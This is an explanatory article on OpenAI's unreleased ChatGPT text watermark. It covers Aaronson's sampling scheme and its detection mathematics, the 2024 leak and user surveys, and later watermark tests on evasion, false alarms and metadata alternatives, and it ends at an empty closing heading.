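# OpenAI's unreleased ChatGPT text watermark and its disclosure in 2024

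## How a text watermark works and how OpenAI came to build one

In August 2024 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had a working tool for detecting text written by its chatbot, ChatGPT, but had not released it. People inside the company had argued about the tool for roughly two years, and it had been ready for about one, according to the opening of the Journal's article, as reproduced in OODA Loop's *There’s a Tool to Catch Students Cheating With ChatGPT*. An OpenAI spokesperson then confirmed to the news site TechCrunch that the company was developing such a tool, according to *ChatGPT writing detector ready, waiting for a release date* (2024).

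The tool relied on a text watermark, a statistical pattern in the words a model chooses as it generates text. Readers can't see the pattern, but a program called a detector can find it with a secret key.

A language model writes one token at a time. A token is a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark, and OpenAI's models of 2022 had about 100,000 of them. At each step, the neural network takes in the text so far and computes a probability for each token. A separate, much simpler program then draws one token at random according to those probabilities. Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) gives the example of a sentence that begins "The weather today was cold and". The next word could easily be "overcast" or "grey", and the random draw decides which, but it will almost certainly not be "sugary". A setting called temperature controls how much chance affects the draw. At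 zero, the program always picks the most probable token.

A watermark changes where the random numbers come from. A standard cryptographic tool, the pseudorandom function, turns a secret key and a few words of text into numbers that look random to anyone without the key. Someone with the key can compute the same numbers again and check whether the words in a passage match them. The watermark adds no hidden characters or extra words to the text.

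### The proposal, the prototype and the classifier

Scott Aaronson, a quantum computing theorist at the University of Texas at Austin, took leave in 2022 to work at OpenAI on what theoretical computer science could do for AI safety. Watermarking became his main project there. *Theory and AI Alignment* dates his proposal to shortly after he started, before ChatGPT came out. In November 2022, he described the idea to a student club in *My AI Safety Lecture for UT Effective Altruism*. He wanted to make it harder to pass off AI text as human in coursework, mass-produced propaganda and impersonations of someone's writing style. He said that the OpenAI engineer Hendrik Kirchner had built a working prototype and that a few hundred tokens seemed to give a reasonable signal. He hoped future GPT releases could include the watermark.

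The lecture covered only the simple case in which all candidate tokens are equally probable. Aaronson stated the general rule in an April 2023 interview with AXRP (2023), a podcast on AI safety research. He never published a paper on it, because by the time he sat down to write one, other researchers had already taken up the scheme and moved on.

In the meantime, OpenAI released a different kind of tool on 31 January 2023: a classifier, which guesses from style whether a text is AI-written and needs no mark placed in it beforehand (O'Brien and Gecker, 2023, *ChatGPT just created a new tool to catch students trying to cheat*). On OpenAI's own test set of English texts, it labelled 26% of the AI-written texts and 9% of the human ones "likely AI-written", according to the company's announcement as quoted in The FPS Review's *OpenAI Shelves AI Classifier for “Low Rate of Accuracy”*. OpenAI also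 warned that the classifier was "very unreliable" on texts of 1,000 characters or fewer, according to DIGIT. Those rates would serve a teacher poorly. If ChatGPT wrote twenty of a hundred essays, the classifier would catch about five of them and wrongly flag about seven of the eighty written by students. OpenAI withdrew it in July 2023, citing its low accuracy.

Aaronson argued that classifiers would always struggle. Language models are built to predict what a person would write, so a better model's text should be harder to tell from a person's, and the makers of classifiers would have to keep improving them to keep up. This now looks too pessimistic. By August 2026 he was sending colleagues who wanted to catch cheating students to Pangram, a commercial classifier, as a first line of defence. But a classifier still has to infer authorship from habits of style that human writers can share,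 while a watermark detector tests for a pattern that somebody deliberately put in the text.

A third approach, provenance metadata, leaves the wording unchanged. Under C2PA, the main standard, the software that makes a file attaches a cryptographically signed note about the file's origin. The note can hold more detail than a watermark, but it is easy to lose. OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) lists screenshots, resizing, format changes and ordinary uploads and downloads among the things that can remove or break it. The note is even easier to lose with prose, because a student who copies three paragraphs from a chat window copies only the words, not any file the note might be attached to.

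A blunter option was to store everything ChatGPT wrote and look up suspicious passages. Aaronson thought that logs might be necessary in serious criminal cases, but he saw two problems with everyday use. People edit what they copy, so the lookup would have to accept partial matches, and a clever person could then use it to learn what other users had been asking for. A match also proves little when anyone might produce the same text, such as a list of the first hundred prime numbers.

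### Aaronson's rule

The simplest way to watermark text is to slightly raise the probabilities of some secretly chosen tokens. This works, but larger increases move the output further from what the model would otherwise have written. Aaronson's rule, which researchers usually call Gumbel-max, leaves the probabilities unchanged.

At each step, the program uses the key and the last few tokens to compute a pseudorandom number r between 0 and 1 for every candidate next token. The network has already assigned each candidate a probability p. The program picks the candidate with the largest value of r^(1/p).

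Suppose there are two candidate words. The first has p = 0.6 and r = 0.3, and the second has p = 0.4 and r = 0.8. The first word's value is 0.3^(1/0.6), or about 0.13. The second word's is 0.8^(1/0.4), or about 0.57, so it is chosen even though the model gave it a lower probability. A different key or different preceding words would change the r values, and the first word might then be chosen.

The exponent ensures that, across all possible keys, each token is chosen with exactly the probability p that the model assigned it. A small p makes 1/p large, and raising a number below 1 to a large power brings it close to zero, so an improbable token can be chosen only when its r is very close to 1. Over all keys, r is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, so the chance that a token's value r^(1/p) stays below some level x is x^p. For a token to be chosen with value x, its own value must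 land at x, which has probability density p·x^(p-1), and every other token's value must stay below x. The other tokens' probabilities add up to 1 - p, so the chance of that is x^(1-p). Multiplying the two gives p, because the powers of x cancel, so the token's chance of being chosen is p whatever the winning value is. In the example, the first word still comes up 60% of the time across keys.

This is the sense in which Aaronson says that the watermark does not reduce quality, and for a single draw this is a theorem. Over many draws, however, the same prompt tends to produce the same answer, because under Gumbel-max the key completely determines the next token, as Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee (2026) point out in *textGrain watermarking is harder to detect*. A user who asks for a second version of a poem would notice. Aaronson suggested mixing watermarked draws with ordinary random ones, which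 weakens the watermark. Christ, Gunn and Zamir (2023), in *Undetectable Watermarks for Language Models*, pursued the stricter goal of a watermark that makes no detectable change to the output distribution, and Aaronson credits them with a substantial improvement on his scheme.

### Detection

The detector has the passage and the key but not the user's prompt, so it cannot work out the probabilities the model used. The scheme's main trick is that detection doesn't require them. For each token in the passage, the detector recomputes r from the key, the token and the few tokens before it, then adds -ln(1 - r) to a running total. The amount added rises from almost nothing when r is near 0 to a large number when r is near 1. In the example above, the winning word, with r = 0.8, adds 1.61, while the losing word would have added 0.36.

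When a person wrote the passage, the r's are unrelated to the choice of words, so they are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the average contribution is 1. In watermarked text, the chosen words tend to have high r's. If two words are equally probable, for example, the rule picks the one with the larger r, which raises the average contribution to 1.5.

For a passage of 100 tokens, each an even choice between two options, the expected total is 150 with the watermark and 100 without. The unmarked total has a standard deviation of 10, so the gap is five standard deviations. If the detector reported a text as marked when its total exceeded about 134, it would wrongly flag about one in a thousand unmarked texts (false positives) and miss about 7% of marked ones (false negatives). With 200 such tokens and the same false-positive rate, it would miss fewer than one in a thousand marked texts.

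A watermark detector's false-positive rate can be calculated from the mathematics of the key, which is an advantage over a classifier. In the idealised model, at least, the rate is the same whether the author writes plainly or ornately.

The number of preceding tokens that feed into r is a design choice. Aaronson told AXRP that he was scoring runs of five tokens, each token together with the four before it. Shorter runs recur often, which makes the favoured combinations easier to notice, but longer runs are more fragile because changing one word changes the score of every run that contains it. With runs of five, changing five well-separated words in the 100-token passage would weaken the mark but leave much of it intact, resetting 25 scores to their unmarked average and lowering the expected total from 150 to 137.5.

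Most of this is useful only if the key stays secret. If OpenAI published it, anyone could check a text without going through the company, but a cheat could also keep editing a text until the detector no longer flagged it, and a prankster could produce offensive text that carried ChatGPT's watermark. Aaronson wanted a version with two keys, a public one for checking and a private one for marking, but said in 2023 that he did not know how to build it.

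### Length and entropy

The assumption of an even choice between two tokens is generous, because the model has little choice over much of any text. In Aaronson's example, the model gives "hill" a probability of more than 99% after "The ball rolls down the". A token with a probability of 1 is chosen whatever its r, so its r is as evenly spread as in human text and adds no signal. The signal therefore depends on entropy, a measure of how much freedom the model has in choosing the next token.

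In a few cases calculated from the formula, the required length rises steeply as that freedom shrinks. The last column gives the number of tokens at which the expected gap between marked and unmarked text reaches five times the unmarked text's standard deviation.

| Choice at every token | Average score per marked token | Tokens needed |
|---|---|---|
| Four equally likely words | 2.08 | about 20 |
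| Two equally likely words | 1.50 | 100 |
| Two words, 90% and 10% | 1.26 | about 380 |
| Two words, 99% and 1% | 1.05 | about 10,700 |
| One forced word | 1.00 | no length is enough |

Aaronson proved a general version, in which the number of tokens needed grows with the inverse square of the average entropy per token but only with the logarithm of the confidence required. Halving the entropy makes the required passage about four times as long, while cutting the error rate from one in a thousand to one in a million only doubles it. The "few hundred tokens" that he reported for Kirchner's prototype would fit text whose typical choice is about as lopsided as the table's 90–10 row, though real prose mixes tokens that have one plausible choice with tokens that have many.

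For the same reason, a watermark will mostly miss some kinds of text. A list of primes has almost no entropy beyond its spacing, and a short answer has too few tokens. When a person asks a chatbot to fix only the grammar of an essay, the mark can be only in the corrections, and Anthropic concedes that these may be too few for it to be detected. Anthropic also expects code to carry less of a mark than other text, because so much of it has to be exact. Aaronson, in *Anthropic’s LLM watermarking*, disagreed in an August 2026 answer to a reader, saying that most code has plenty of entropy in its variable names, its whitespace and the many valid ways of solving each small problem. The reader replied that automatic formatters remove the choice of whitespace and that models copy the conventions of the code around them. This seems a fair objection, but neither of them offered measurements.

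### Was this the tool in the Journal's report?

No public source establishes that the tool the Journal described used exactly this rule. The closest link is Aaronson's 2026 account. He writes that Kirchner implemented and tested his scheme at OpenAI and that the company's leadership decided against deploying watermarking, and he refers readers to the Journal's article for more. *OpenAI's unreleased ChatGPT detector* summarizes the Journal's description of a tool that altered how ChatGPT selected tokens and returned a score for how likely it was that ChatGPT had written all or part of a document, with a claimed effectiveness of 99.9% given enough new text. That description fits Aaronson's scheme, but it would also fit nearly any text watermark, including SynthID-Text, the related scheme that Google DeepMind built for its Gemini models. OpenAI also had many months after the first prototype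 to change the details, and textGrain, the watermark it announced in October 2026, follows a different rule.

Aaronson's scheme is therefore the best public account of OpenAI's approach in those years. The figures calculated above apply to his rule, but the 99.9% figure is for a tool whose exact design OpenAI has not published.

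## What the leaked documents, the user surveys and OpenAI's statement said

The Journal's reporters relied on internal OpenAI documents and people familiar with the matter, one of whom said the tool could be released just by pressing a button. Daily Nous' *OpenAI Has Kept Secret an Accurate ChatGPT Detector for Two Years* (2024), a post on a news site for philosophers, reproduces the central passages. If the debate had lasted two years by August 2024, it would have begun around the summer of 2022, before ChatGPT existed. The tool would have been ready around the summer of 2023, about when OpenAI withdrew its classifier. Futurism's *It's just a matter of pressing a button* dates OpenAI's first discussions of a watermark to ChatGPT's release, which conflicts with when Aaronson says he made his proposal.

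### The 99.9% figure

According to the internal documents, the watermark was 99.9% effective "when enough new text is created by ChatGPT". Some outlets left out this condition. BGR's *OpenAI has a tool that can tell if you use ChatGPT* (2024), for example, reported that the tool could detect 99.9% of ChatGPT's text.

Even with the condition, the figure is hard to interpret, because no published account of the documents specifies how much text is enough or what kind of error makes up the other 0.1%. It could mean that the detector catches 999 of every 1,000 watermarked texts, in which case a teacher could not use it to estimate the risk to honest students. It could instead mean that the detector clears 999 of every 1,000 unmarked texts, in which case a university that checked 10,000 honest essays would wrongly flag about ten. The condition also specifies "new" text, and a student who asks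 ChatGPT to correct an essay gets back mostly old text.

Justin Fisher, commenting on the Daily Nous post, said that readers should take the 99.9% figure "with a huge grain of salt". He argued that any faint statistical pattern shows up in a large enough sample, and that as far as anyone outside OpenAI knew, "enough" text could mean many books' worth. That seems too pessimistic, given that Aaronson had reported a reasonable signal from a few hundred tokens. But Fisher also pointed out that students would hand in short, lightly altered texts, which the figure doesn't cover.

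### The two surveys

The documents also described two surveys from April 2023, according to the Journal's report, which the software developer Simon Willison quoted on his blog. In a worldwide survey that OpenAI commissioned, supporters of an AI detection tool outnumbered opponents by four to one. In OpenAI's survey of ChatGPT users, 69% expected technology for detecting cheating to lead to false accusations of using AI, and almost 30% said they would "use ChatGPT less" if OpenAI added watermarks "and a rival didn't".

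The first survey may be a poll of 18,000 people in nine countries that OpenAI commissioned in 2023 on disclosing and detecting AI-generated content. OpenAI (2024) had already mentioned this poll in a public case study for the Partnership on AI, a nonprofit that develops guidelines for AI companies. The year and subject fit, but no source states that the two surveys are the same. The four-to-one ratio leaves out people with no opinion, so it could mean 80% in favour and 20% against, or 40% in favour and 10% against with half the respondents undecided. The ratio also doesn't show whether people would still want the tool after hearing about its errors.

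The published accounts of the user survey give no sample size, full questionnaire or explanation of how OpenAI chose the respondents. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Leadership Split Over In-House AI Watermarking Technology* describes them as loyal users who objected mainly because the technology could expose cheating and plagiarism. The Journal's wording, as Willison quotes it, does not include that reason.

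The 69% figure measures what users expected of detection technology in general. In early 2023, the detectors most users had heard of were classifiers, including OpenAI's own unreliable one. Given those tools, it was reasonable to expect false accusations, but that expectation is weak evidence of how often a watermark detector would cause them. According to the Journal's timeline, the watermark tool wasn't ready until some months after the survey, so ordinary users could not have judged it from experience.

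Reporters got the 30% figure wrong more often than any other. Futurism wrote that these users would stop using ChatGPT, and BGR opened its article with the same claim but gave the correct wording further down. Users had said only that they would use it less, and the difference matters commercially. Assuming the 30% used ChatGPT as much as everyone else, total use would fall by 3% if each of them cut back by a tenth and by 15% if each cut back by half. The published results don't indicate how much these users would cut back.

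Stated intentions are also a poor guide to behaviour. It is easy to say in a survey that one would use a product less, while switching means finding another chatbot and getting used to it. Users could easily forget about an invisible watermark until somebody checked a text. The survey could also understate the effect, since people who use ChatGPT to cheat may not want to tell OpenAI how much detection would bother them. The answers do show that a sizeable minority disliked the idea enough to say so. Because the question specified a rival without watermarks, the answers indicate how users might react if OpenAI acted alone, but not how many would cut back if every major chatbot marked its text.

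### The debate inside OpenAI

Futurism quotes the Journal as saying that the user survey "loomed large" over OpenAI's later discussions. The Journal described employees as wavering between the company's stated commitment to transparency and their wish to attract and keep users. According to Digital Watch's *OpenAI delays release of anti-cheating tool*, those who favoured release argued that its benefits outweighed the risks, because a student could now produce an essay in seconds and teachers needed help.

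Supporters of the watermark could also cite OpenAI's tests, which found that it did not make ChatGPT's writing worse, as opponents had worried it would. The published accounts don't explain how the company measured quality, but the result matches what one would expect from the mathematics of a scheme like Aaronson's. The opponents' remaining objections were about what people would do with the tool.

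OpenAI staff discussed who should have the detector. If only a few people had it, most teachers would get no help, but if too many did, bad actors could work out the watermarking technique, according to BGR. The Decoder's *OpenAI has a "highly accurate" ChatGPT text detector, but won't release it* (2024) reports that staff discussed giving it directly to educators, or to outside companies that help schools find plagiarism and AI-written work.

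OpenAI had already compromised on image detection in May 2024, when it invited research laboratories and research-oriented journalism nonprofits to apply for access to a classifier that recognises images from DALL·E 3, its image generator. In internal tests, the classifier caught about 98% of DALL·E 3 images and wrongly tagged fewer than about 0.5% of images that were not AI-generated. It also flagged 5–10% of images from other companies' generators. Similar limited access to the text detector would have let outsiders test it, but would have done little to help an ordinary school.

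The Decoder gives the fullest account of the debate at the time of the leak. OpenAI had last discussed the watermark in early June and had decided to look at less controversial alternatives. It wanted an internal plan by the autumn for influencing public opinion and legislation. Without one, the company would risk its "credibility as responsible actors". OpenAI could have met this concern without releasing the tool, by backing a law or choosing a different method, although the concern is sometimes taken as an argument for release.

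### OpenAI's public explanation

On 4 August 2024, the day of the Journal's report, OpenAI updated its May blog post, *Understanding the source of what we see and hear online* (2024). In the update, the company confirmed that it had developed a text watermarking method and said it was still considering the method while researching alternatives.

OpenAI began its statement by saying that it had put audio and visual content first because people widely considered it riskier at that stage of the models' capabilities. This matched the voluntary commitments OpenAI had signed at the White House in July 2023, which promised to develop ways for users to tell whether "audio or visual content" was AI-generated but left out text. This order of work explains why text might come later, but it explains less well why OpenAI held back a text tool that, by the Journal's account, was already finished.

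OpenAI called the watermark "highly accurate" and effective even against "localized tampering, such as paraphrasing", but less effective against changes to the whole text, such as translating it or having another model reword it. A user could also remove the watermark without a second program by asking ChatGPT to put a special character between all the words, then deleting those characters. If the watermark works like Aaronson's, this succeeds because the numbers used to choose each word depend partly on the special characters before it. Once the user deletes those, the detector computes different numbers, which no longer match the words. OpenAI wrote that these weaknesses made the watermark "trivial to circumvention by bad actors".

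OpenAI was also concerned about fairness. Its research, which it did not publish in the update, suggested that the watermark could affect some groups disproportionately, for example by stigmatising AI as a writing aid for non-native English speakers. This harm differs from a false accusation because a more accurate detector would not prevent it. Someone who writes a report in their second language and has ChatGPT polish it may have broken no rule, but a correct detection could still lead a reader to think less of the work.

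In the update, OpenAI also said it was in the early stages of exploring signed metadata for text, which has the advantage that cryptographic signatures produce no false positives. A watermark's false-positive rate might be low, it said, but even a low rate would produce many false alarms across a very large number of texts. At one error in a thousand, for example, a million unmarked texts would yield about a thousand false alarms. But whoever runs a watermark detector can require stronger evidence before reporting a match. At one error in a million, the same texts would yield about one false alarm, though the detector would need longer passages.

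Metadata also has the weakness that OpenAI criticized in the watermark. In *Response to NIST Executive Order on AI*, its February 2024 letter to the US standards agency NIST, OpenAI wrote that metadata is easy to remove from images and videos and creates no "meaningful barrier" for bad actors. It attached metadata to DALL·E 3 images anyway. Its preference for metadata in text makes more sense if the company worried more about false accusations than about missed cheating, since nobody would be accused because a text lacked a signature.

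The spokesperson's statement to TechCrunch was shorter and vaguer. Ha (2024), in *OpenAI says it's taking a 'deliberate approach' to releasing tools*, quoted the spokesperson as calling the method "technically promising" but subject to "important risks". The spokesperson justified the delay by citing "the complexities involved and its likely impact on the broader ecosystem beyond OpenAI". The "broader ecosystem" could include schools, rival companies or people who write with AI. A month later, an OpenAI spokesperson gave Axios much the same answer.

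For more detail, the update referred readers to the Partnership on AI case study from March 2024, which is almost entirely about images. Its only information on text watermarking is that OpenAI hired a researcher in 2022 to work on the subject. It does not mention a finished method, although by the Journal's timeline the tool had been ready for more than half a year by then.

The case study helps explain OpenAI's caution. OpenAI had released its text classifier with clear warnings, but people still relied on it for consequential decisions. It concluded that users may overlook a tool's limitations and trust its results too much. It would therefore move slowly on images until a method's benefits were "significantly greater than the risk of over-confidence", and it said that how to recognise that point was an open question. The lesson is reasonable, but a standard with no stated threshold can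 justify a long delay.

Neither the August update nor the case study mentions the survey in which nearly 30% of users said they would use ChatGPT less. TechSpot concluded that this result was probably the main reason for the delay, and Futurism saw little other risk to OpenAI in a release. The survey featured prominently in the internal discussions, so the fear of losing users probably contributed to the delay. That doesn't make the published reasons false, and employees could have had both concerns.

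### Would a watermark work if only one company used it?

Willison thought the Journal's headline, about a tool to catch cheating students, made the issue sound simpler than it was. He wrote that watermarking might make sense if ChatGPT were the only product of its kind, but several companies sold capable models, and a determined cheat could choose one that didn't mark its text. He therefore considered a watermark "both ineffective and a competitive disadvantage" for the company that added it.

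A letter in the AI newsletter The Batch, *Watermarking is a No-Go*, had made a similar case before the leak, using students and marketers as examples. If search engines ranked AI-written pages lower, marketers would pay for text that search engines couldn't identify. The letter argued that a company with a near-monopoly could add a watermark, but that nobody should hope for a monopoly. It also predicted that some companies would talk about developing watermarks without ever using them.

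Willison's claim that a watermark would put OpenAI at a competitive disadvantage is plausible, and OpenAI's own survey supports it. His claim that it would be ineffective is too strong, because it assumes that most people who want to hide their use of AI would bother to switch. A commenter on Daily Nous with 15 years of teaching experience doubted this. In his experience, students who cheat mostly make no effort to cover their tracks, and he compared a watermark to a speed limit, which slows most drivers even though a few ignore it. The survey gives his view some support, since more than 70% of users did not say they would use ChatGPT less. However, the people most likely to cheat may be concentrated among those who said they would.

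Some people also had reasons other than cheating to avoid a watermark. Another commenter imagined a government report that was at least as good as any other, but that readers would reject if they learned AI had helped write it. Marking such work could make people less productive without improving its quality. A third replied that the readers' likely rejection was a reason to tell them.

The usual answer to the competition argument is to require every major company to mark its text. A user who disliked watermarks would then have no comparable rival to turn to, and the condition in OpenAI's survey question would no longer hold. One Daily Nous reader wanted governments to require watermarks and public detectors, and pointed out that printer manufacturers had put tiny tracking dots on pages for decades. Other readers disagreed about what would happen without a law. One expected competitors to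 follow OpenAI to avoid looking irresponsible, while another expected them to leave their text unmarked to gain an advantage.

The Batch's letter expressed doubt that even a law would be enough, because providers in other countries could ignore it. A country can partly answer this objection by applying its rules to any service sold there, wherever the provider is based, but models that people download and run themselves are harder to cover. Chris Callison-Burch, a computer scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, told Axios (*Teachers still can't trust AI text checkers*, 2024) that watermarking was an "excellent idea" but not enough against plagiarism, because it needed widespread adoption and sophisticated users could turn to open-source software. Aaronson's type of watermark is especially easy to avoid this way, because a person who runs the model on their own computer can use an ordinary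 program to draw the tokens.

Nate Sharadin, another commenter on Daily Nous, objected that a company's detector can show only whether a text came from that company's model. Even under common rules, a teacher with a suspicious essay would have to try each company's detector, unless the rules also required a shared place to check.

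## What tests show about evasion, false alarms and non-native speakers

*On the Reliability of Watermarks for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer, Geiping et al., 2024) measured how well a text watermark survives rewriting. The academic study first circulated in 2023, more than a year before OpenAI gave evasion as a reason for caution, and it tested a simpler kind of watermark than Aaronson's. For each new token, a program used a key and the previous token to label a quarter of the vocabulary "green", then made the green tokens more likely. Ordinary text contains about 25% green tokens, so a share well above that indicates the watermark.

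### Rewriting by machines and people

In the machine tests, a small Llama model wrote the watermarked passages. GPT-3.5, which then powered ChatGPT, and Dipper, a model built for paraphrasing, reworded them. The researchers measured how often the detector scored a randomly chosen watermarked text above a randomly chosen unmarked one, where guessing would give 50%. Before rewording, the figure was above 99.9%. Rewording lowered it by 5 to 15 percentage points for passages of about 200 tokens, and by less than 10 points for passages of 600 tokens, even though Dipper shortened the longer passages to about 500 tokens and GPT-3.5 to about 300.

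Those results would be less useful to a teacher than they sound. If the scores of marked and unmarked texts follow bell curves of equal width, a detector that ranks 85% of pairs correctly catches only about 20% of marked texts at a false-positive rate of 1%. The researchers also inserted 150 marked tokens into human passages of 600 tokens, much as a student might paste a paragraph into an essay. The detector still ranked more than 95% of pairs correctly, but on the same assumption it would catch only about half of such essays at a 1% false-positive rate.

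For the human test, volunteers rewrote watermarked answers to questions from a Reddit forum, with the explicit goal of removing the watermark. Their rewrites weakened it more than the machine rewrites did. After strong human paraphrasing, the detector could still find the watermark, but it needed about 800 tokens on average, or some 600 words, at a false-positive rate of one in 100,000.

The watermark survived because people who reword a text tend to keep some of its phrases and long words, which carry some of the signal. The study estimates the number of tokens needed for detection as z²(1 - γ)/(ε²γ), where γ is the normal share of green tokens, ε is the proportional excess left after rewriting, and z is the number of standard deviations required for detection. With γ at 25%, a rewritten text with about 31.5% green tokens would need roughly 800 tokens at the study's strict threshold, and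 roughly 240 at a false-positive rate of 1%. Halving the remaining excess would quadruple both numbers.

Detectors can still identify reworded text if it keeps some of the watermark signal and is long enough. This is more favourable than OpenAI's 2024 statement suggested, but the study used a watermark that distorts the model's probabilities, and today's models can probably reword a passage more thoroughly than GPT-3.5 could. Aaronson concedes that a little extra work can remove watermarks like his.

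### How textGrain works

OpenAI released its own test figures in October 2026, together with textGrain. With textGrain, the key only influences the choice of the next token, whereas in Aaronson's scheme the key and the preceding words determine it.

樊 (2026) gives a simplified example in *AI写的字，开始自带“暗号”*, a Chinese newspaper interview with Li Xiang, first author on OpenAI's technical report on textGrain. Suppose the model is equally likely to call the weather "warm" or "cold". Under half of all keys, "warm" has a 70% chance, and under the other half it has a 30% chance. Averaged over the keys, each word still comes up half the time. A 70–30 choice has about 88% of the entropy of an even one, so the key removes about 12% of the model's freedom. Under Aaronson's rule, it would remove all of it. OpenAI limits this share with what it calls an entropy budget.

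At each step, the full method uses the key and the preceding tokens to sort the vocabulary into blocks and fill a table with random numbers, with one row per block and several columns. It then divides each block's probability among the columns so that as much as possible falls on high numbers. The shares must add up to the model's original probabilities, and the division must stay within the entropy budget. The program uses the key to pick a column, then uses fresh randomness to draw a block from that column and a token from that block. To test a passage, the detector rebuilds the tables and checks whether the tokens tend to match high numbers.

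The fresh randomness lets ChatGPT answer the same prompt in different ways, which solves the repetition problem in Aaronson's scheme, but it also weakens the evidence that a text is watermarked. *TextSeal2* (Sander, Fernandez and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Meta, proves that a watermark that preserves the model's average probabilities cannot gain more evidence per token than the entropy it removes.

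### How often the detector finds textGrain

At a target false-positive rate of 1%, OpenAI's detector found the watermark in about 80% of 200-token psychology passages and about 95% of 400-token ones (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change*). Rates for mathematics were "substantially lower" because the model has less choice of words. If the psychology rates kept improving at the same pace, detection would reach 99.9% at very roughly 1,000 tokens. This is only an extrapolation for a different tool, but it suggests that the "enough new text" in OpenAI's earlier documents is closer to a long essay than to many books.

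Tests by rival companies gave somewhat different results. Sander and colleagues ran textGrain on a small open model and detected the mark in 89% of 200-token answers at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, a stricter threshold than OpenAI's. The detection rate fell to 67% with speculative decoding, a common way to speed up generation in which a smaller model drafts several tokens and the larger one checks them. OpenAI's procedure for this case raised it to 84% but was somewhat slower. Detection can therefore depend as much on the model, the kind of text and the serving method as on the watermark itself.

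Each company has also found its own mark at least as good as the others. OpenAI said that textGrain "matched or exceeded" the alternatives it tried, and Meta reported that TextSeal2 performs as well as textGrain in ordinary use and better under speculative decoding. Mistral's *Keyrings and TextOrca*, published in December 2026, reports that at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the company's mark was detected in 91–95% of 256-token texts, a higher rate than for textGrain or TextSeal2.

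### What editing does to the mark

In OpenAI's tests on 400-token passages, detection fell from 92% to 66% when synonyms replaced 10% of the words, and to 17% when they replaced 25%, according to 樊. Rijo reports that rewording or translating a text mostly erases the watermark. OpenAI's *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* (2026) describes text watermarking and detection as "early technologies with significant limitations".

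These figures seem to conflict with OpenAI's 2024 claim that its method was effective against localized tampering, since swapping in a few dozen synonyms in a 300-word passage would ordinarily count as a local edit. But the 2024 tool may have used a different method, and OpenAI did not say how long its test passages were or how much of them it changed.

A calculation can show whether the change of method is likely to explain the difference. It uses Aaronson's rule with runs of five tokens, and assumes text in which every choice is between a word with a 90% probability and one with a 10% probability. Replacing one token in ten at random changes 41% of the runs, and replacing one in four changes 76%. The table compares the resulting detection rates with OpenAI's measurements, for 400 tokens and a 1% false-positive rate.

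| Share replaced | textGrain, measured | Aaronson's rule, calculated |
|---|---|---|
| None | 92% | about 99% |
| 10% | 66% | about 70% |
| 25% | 17% | about 13% |

The two columns are close, although the right-hand one depends on an idealised text, so the steep fall can be explained without a switch from Aaronson's scheme to textGrain. Any watermark that ties each token to its neighbours loses several scores for each changed word, and a detector with a fixed threshold then misses many more texts. Longer texts withstand light editing better. At 800 tokens, the calculated detection rate recovers to about 95% when 10% of words are replaced, but stays below 30% when 25% are replaced. OpenAI's 2024 claim could well have been true of long texts with a few changes, but it would have been misleading about a short essay in which a student had swapped many words for synonyms.

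### A limit on detecting textGrain

Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee compared the two schemes and proved that textGrain is detectable in a smaller range of heavily edited texts than the other. In their analysis, as the text length n grows, the share of tokens that still carry the mark after editing shrinks in proportion to n^(-p), so a larger p means heavier editing. The text's unpredictability, measured as one minus the probability of the most likely token, shrinks in proportion to n^(-q), so a larger q means more predictable text.

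Aaronson's mark remains detectable as long as 2p + q is less than 1, while textGrain remains detectable as long as 2p + 2q is less than 1. If q is 0.4, for example, Aaronson's mark remains detectable for any p below 0.3, but textGrain only for p below 0.1. If q is 0, so that the text stays equally free however long it gets, the limits are the same. Within the limit, a suitable detector's error rates fall towards zero as the text grows, but beyond it even the best possible detector ends up no better than guessing.

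This asymptotic result describes what happens as texts become endlessly long. It shows that no better detector can close the gap under the paper's assumptions. It does not give a detection rate for a 400-token essay, where fixed factors that the theorem ignores could matter more than p and q. The proof also assumes that edits hit tokens at random and that textGrain's table keeps the same number of columns. If the number of columns grows with the text and the entropy budget stays large enough, the detectable range widens.

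A watermark that allows varied answers need not be fragile. Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee construct a toy scheme that removes as much entropy as textGrain but remains detectable where textGrain does not, so the loss of detectability comes from how textGrain builds its table. They also show that the detector in OpenAI's report, which adds up the scores, misses more texts than necessary when a fixed share of the tokens has changed. OpenAI could therefore improve detection somewhat without changing the text that ChatGPT writes.

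### How many flags would be wrong?

In 2024, OpenAI warned about the number of false alarms. But a teacher needs to know what share of flags are wrong, which depends on how many texts carry the watermark.

Suppose a detector checks a million essays, 10% of them watermarked, and finds 80% of the watermarked ones with a false-positive rate of 1%. It correctly flags 80,000 essays and misses 20,000. It also flags 9,000 of the 900,000 unmarked essays, so about one flag in ten is wrong. The table shows results under different assumptions. Its last row uses a bell-curve model to estimate how many watermarked essays the same detector would still find with a stricter threshold.

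| Watermarked essays | False-positive rate | Correct flags | Wrong flags | Share of flags that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1% | 80,000 | 9,000 | 10% |
| 1% | 1% | 8,000 | 9,900 | 55% |
| 10% | 0.1% | about 53,000 | 900 | about 2% |

At a 1% false-alarm rate, OpenAI's worry is well founded. A student who hands in twenty honest essays would have about an 18% chance of at least one false flag, and in a school where few people use ChatGPT, most flags could be wrong. A stricter threshold could cut false alarms tenfold, but it would lose about a third of the correct flags on 200-token passages, and fewer on longer ones. An institution that mainly wants to avoid accusing honest students could accept that loss. It could also treat a flag only as a reason for a person to look more closely, as 樊 recommends.

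### Would signed metadata do better?

OpenAI's claim that signed metadata has no false positives is right in practice, because nobody can forge a valid signature without the signing key. In the example above, metadata would produce no wrong flags, but it would miss every student who copied only the words from the chat window.

Metadata can mislead even when it stays with the file. If the signature covers the exact wording, correcting one comma breaks it, but if it covers only a label attached to the file, the label can remain after a person has rewritten the whole document. 樊 counts that persistence as an advantage over watermarks, which rewording damages, but it also means a genuine label may describe text that is no longer there.

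Metadata is more useful when the writer wants to show where a text came from, for example when a news agency sends a client an AI-written summary through software that preserves the label. The European Commission's *Technical Solutions for Marking and Detecting AI-Generated Text Content* (2026) covers five approaches (metadata, watermarks, structural marks, logs and detection of unmarked text) and describes limitations of each.

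### Non-native speakers

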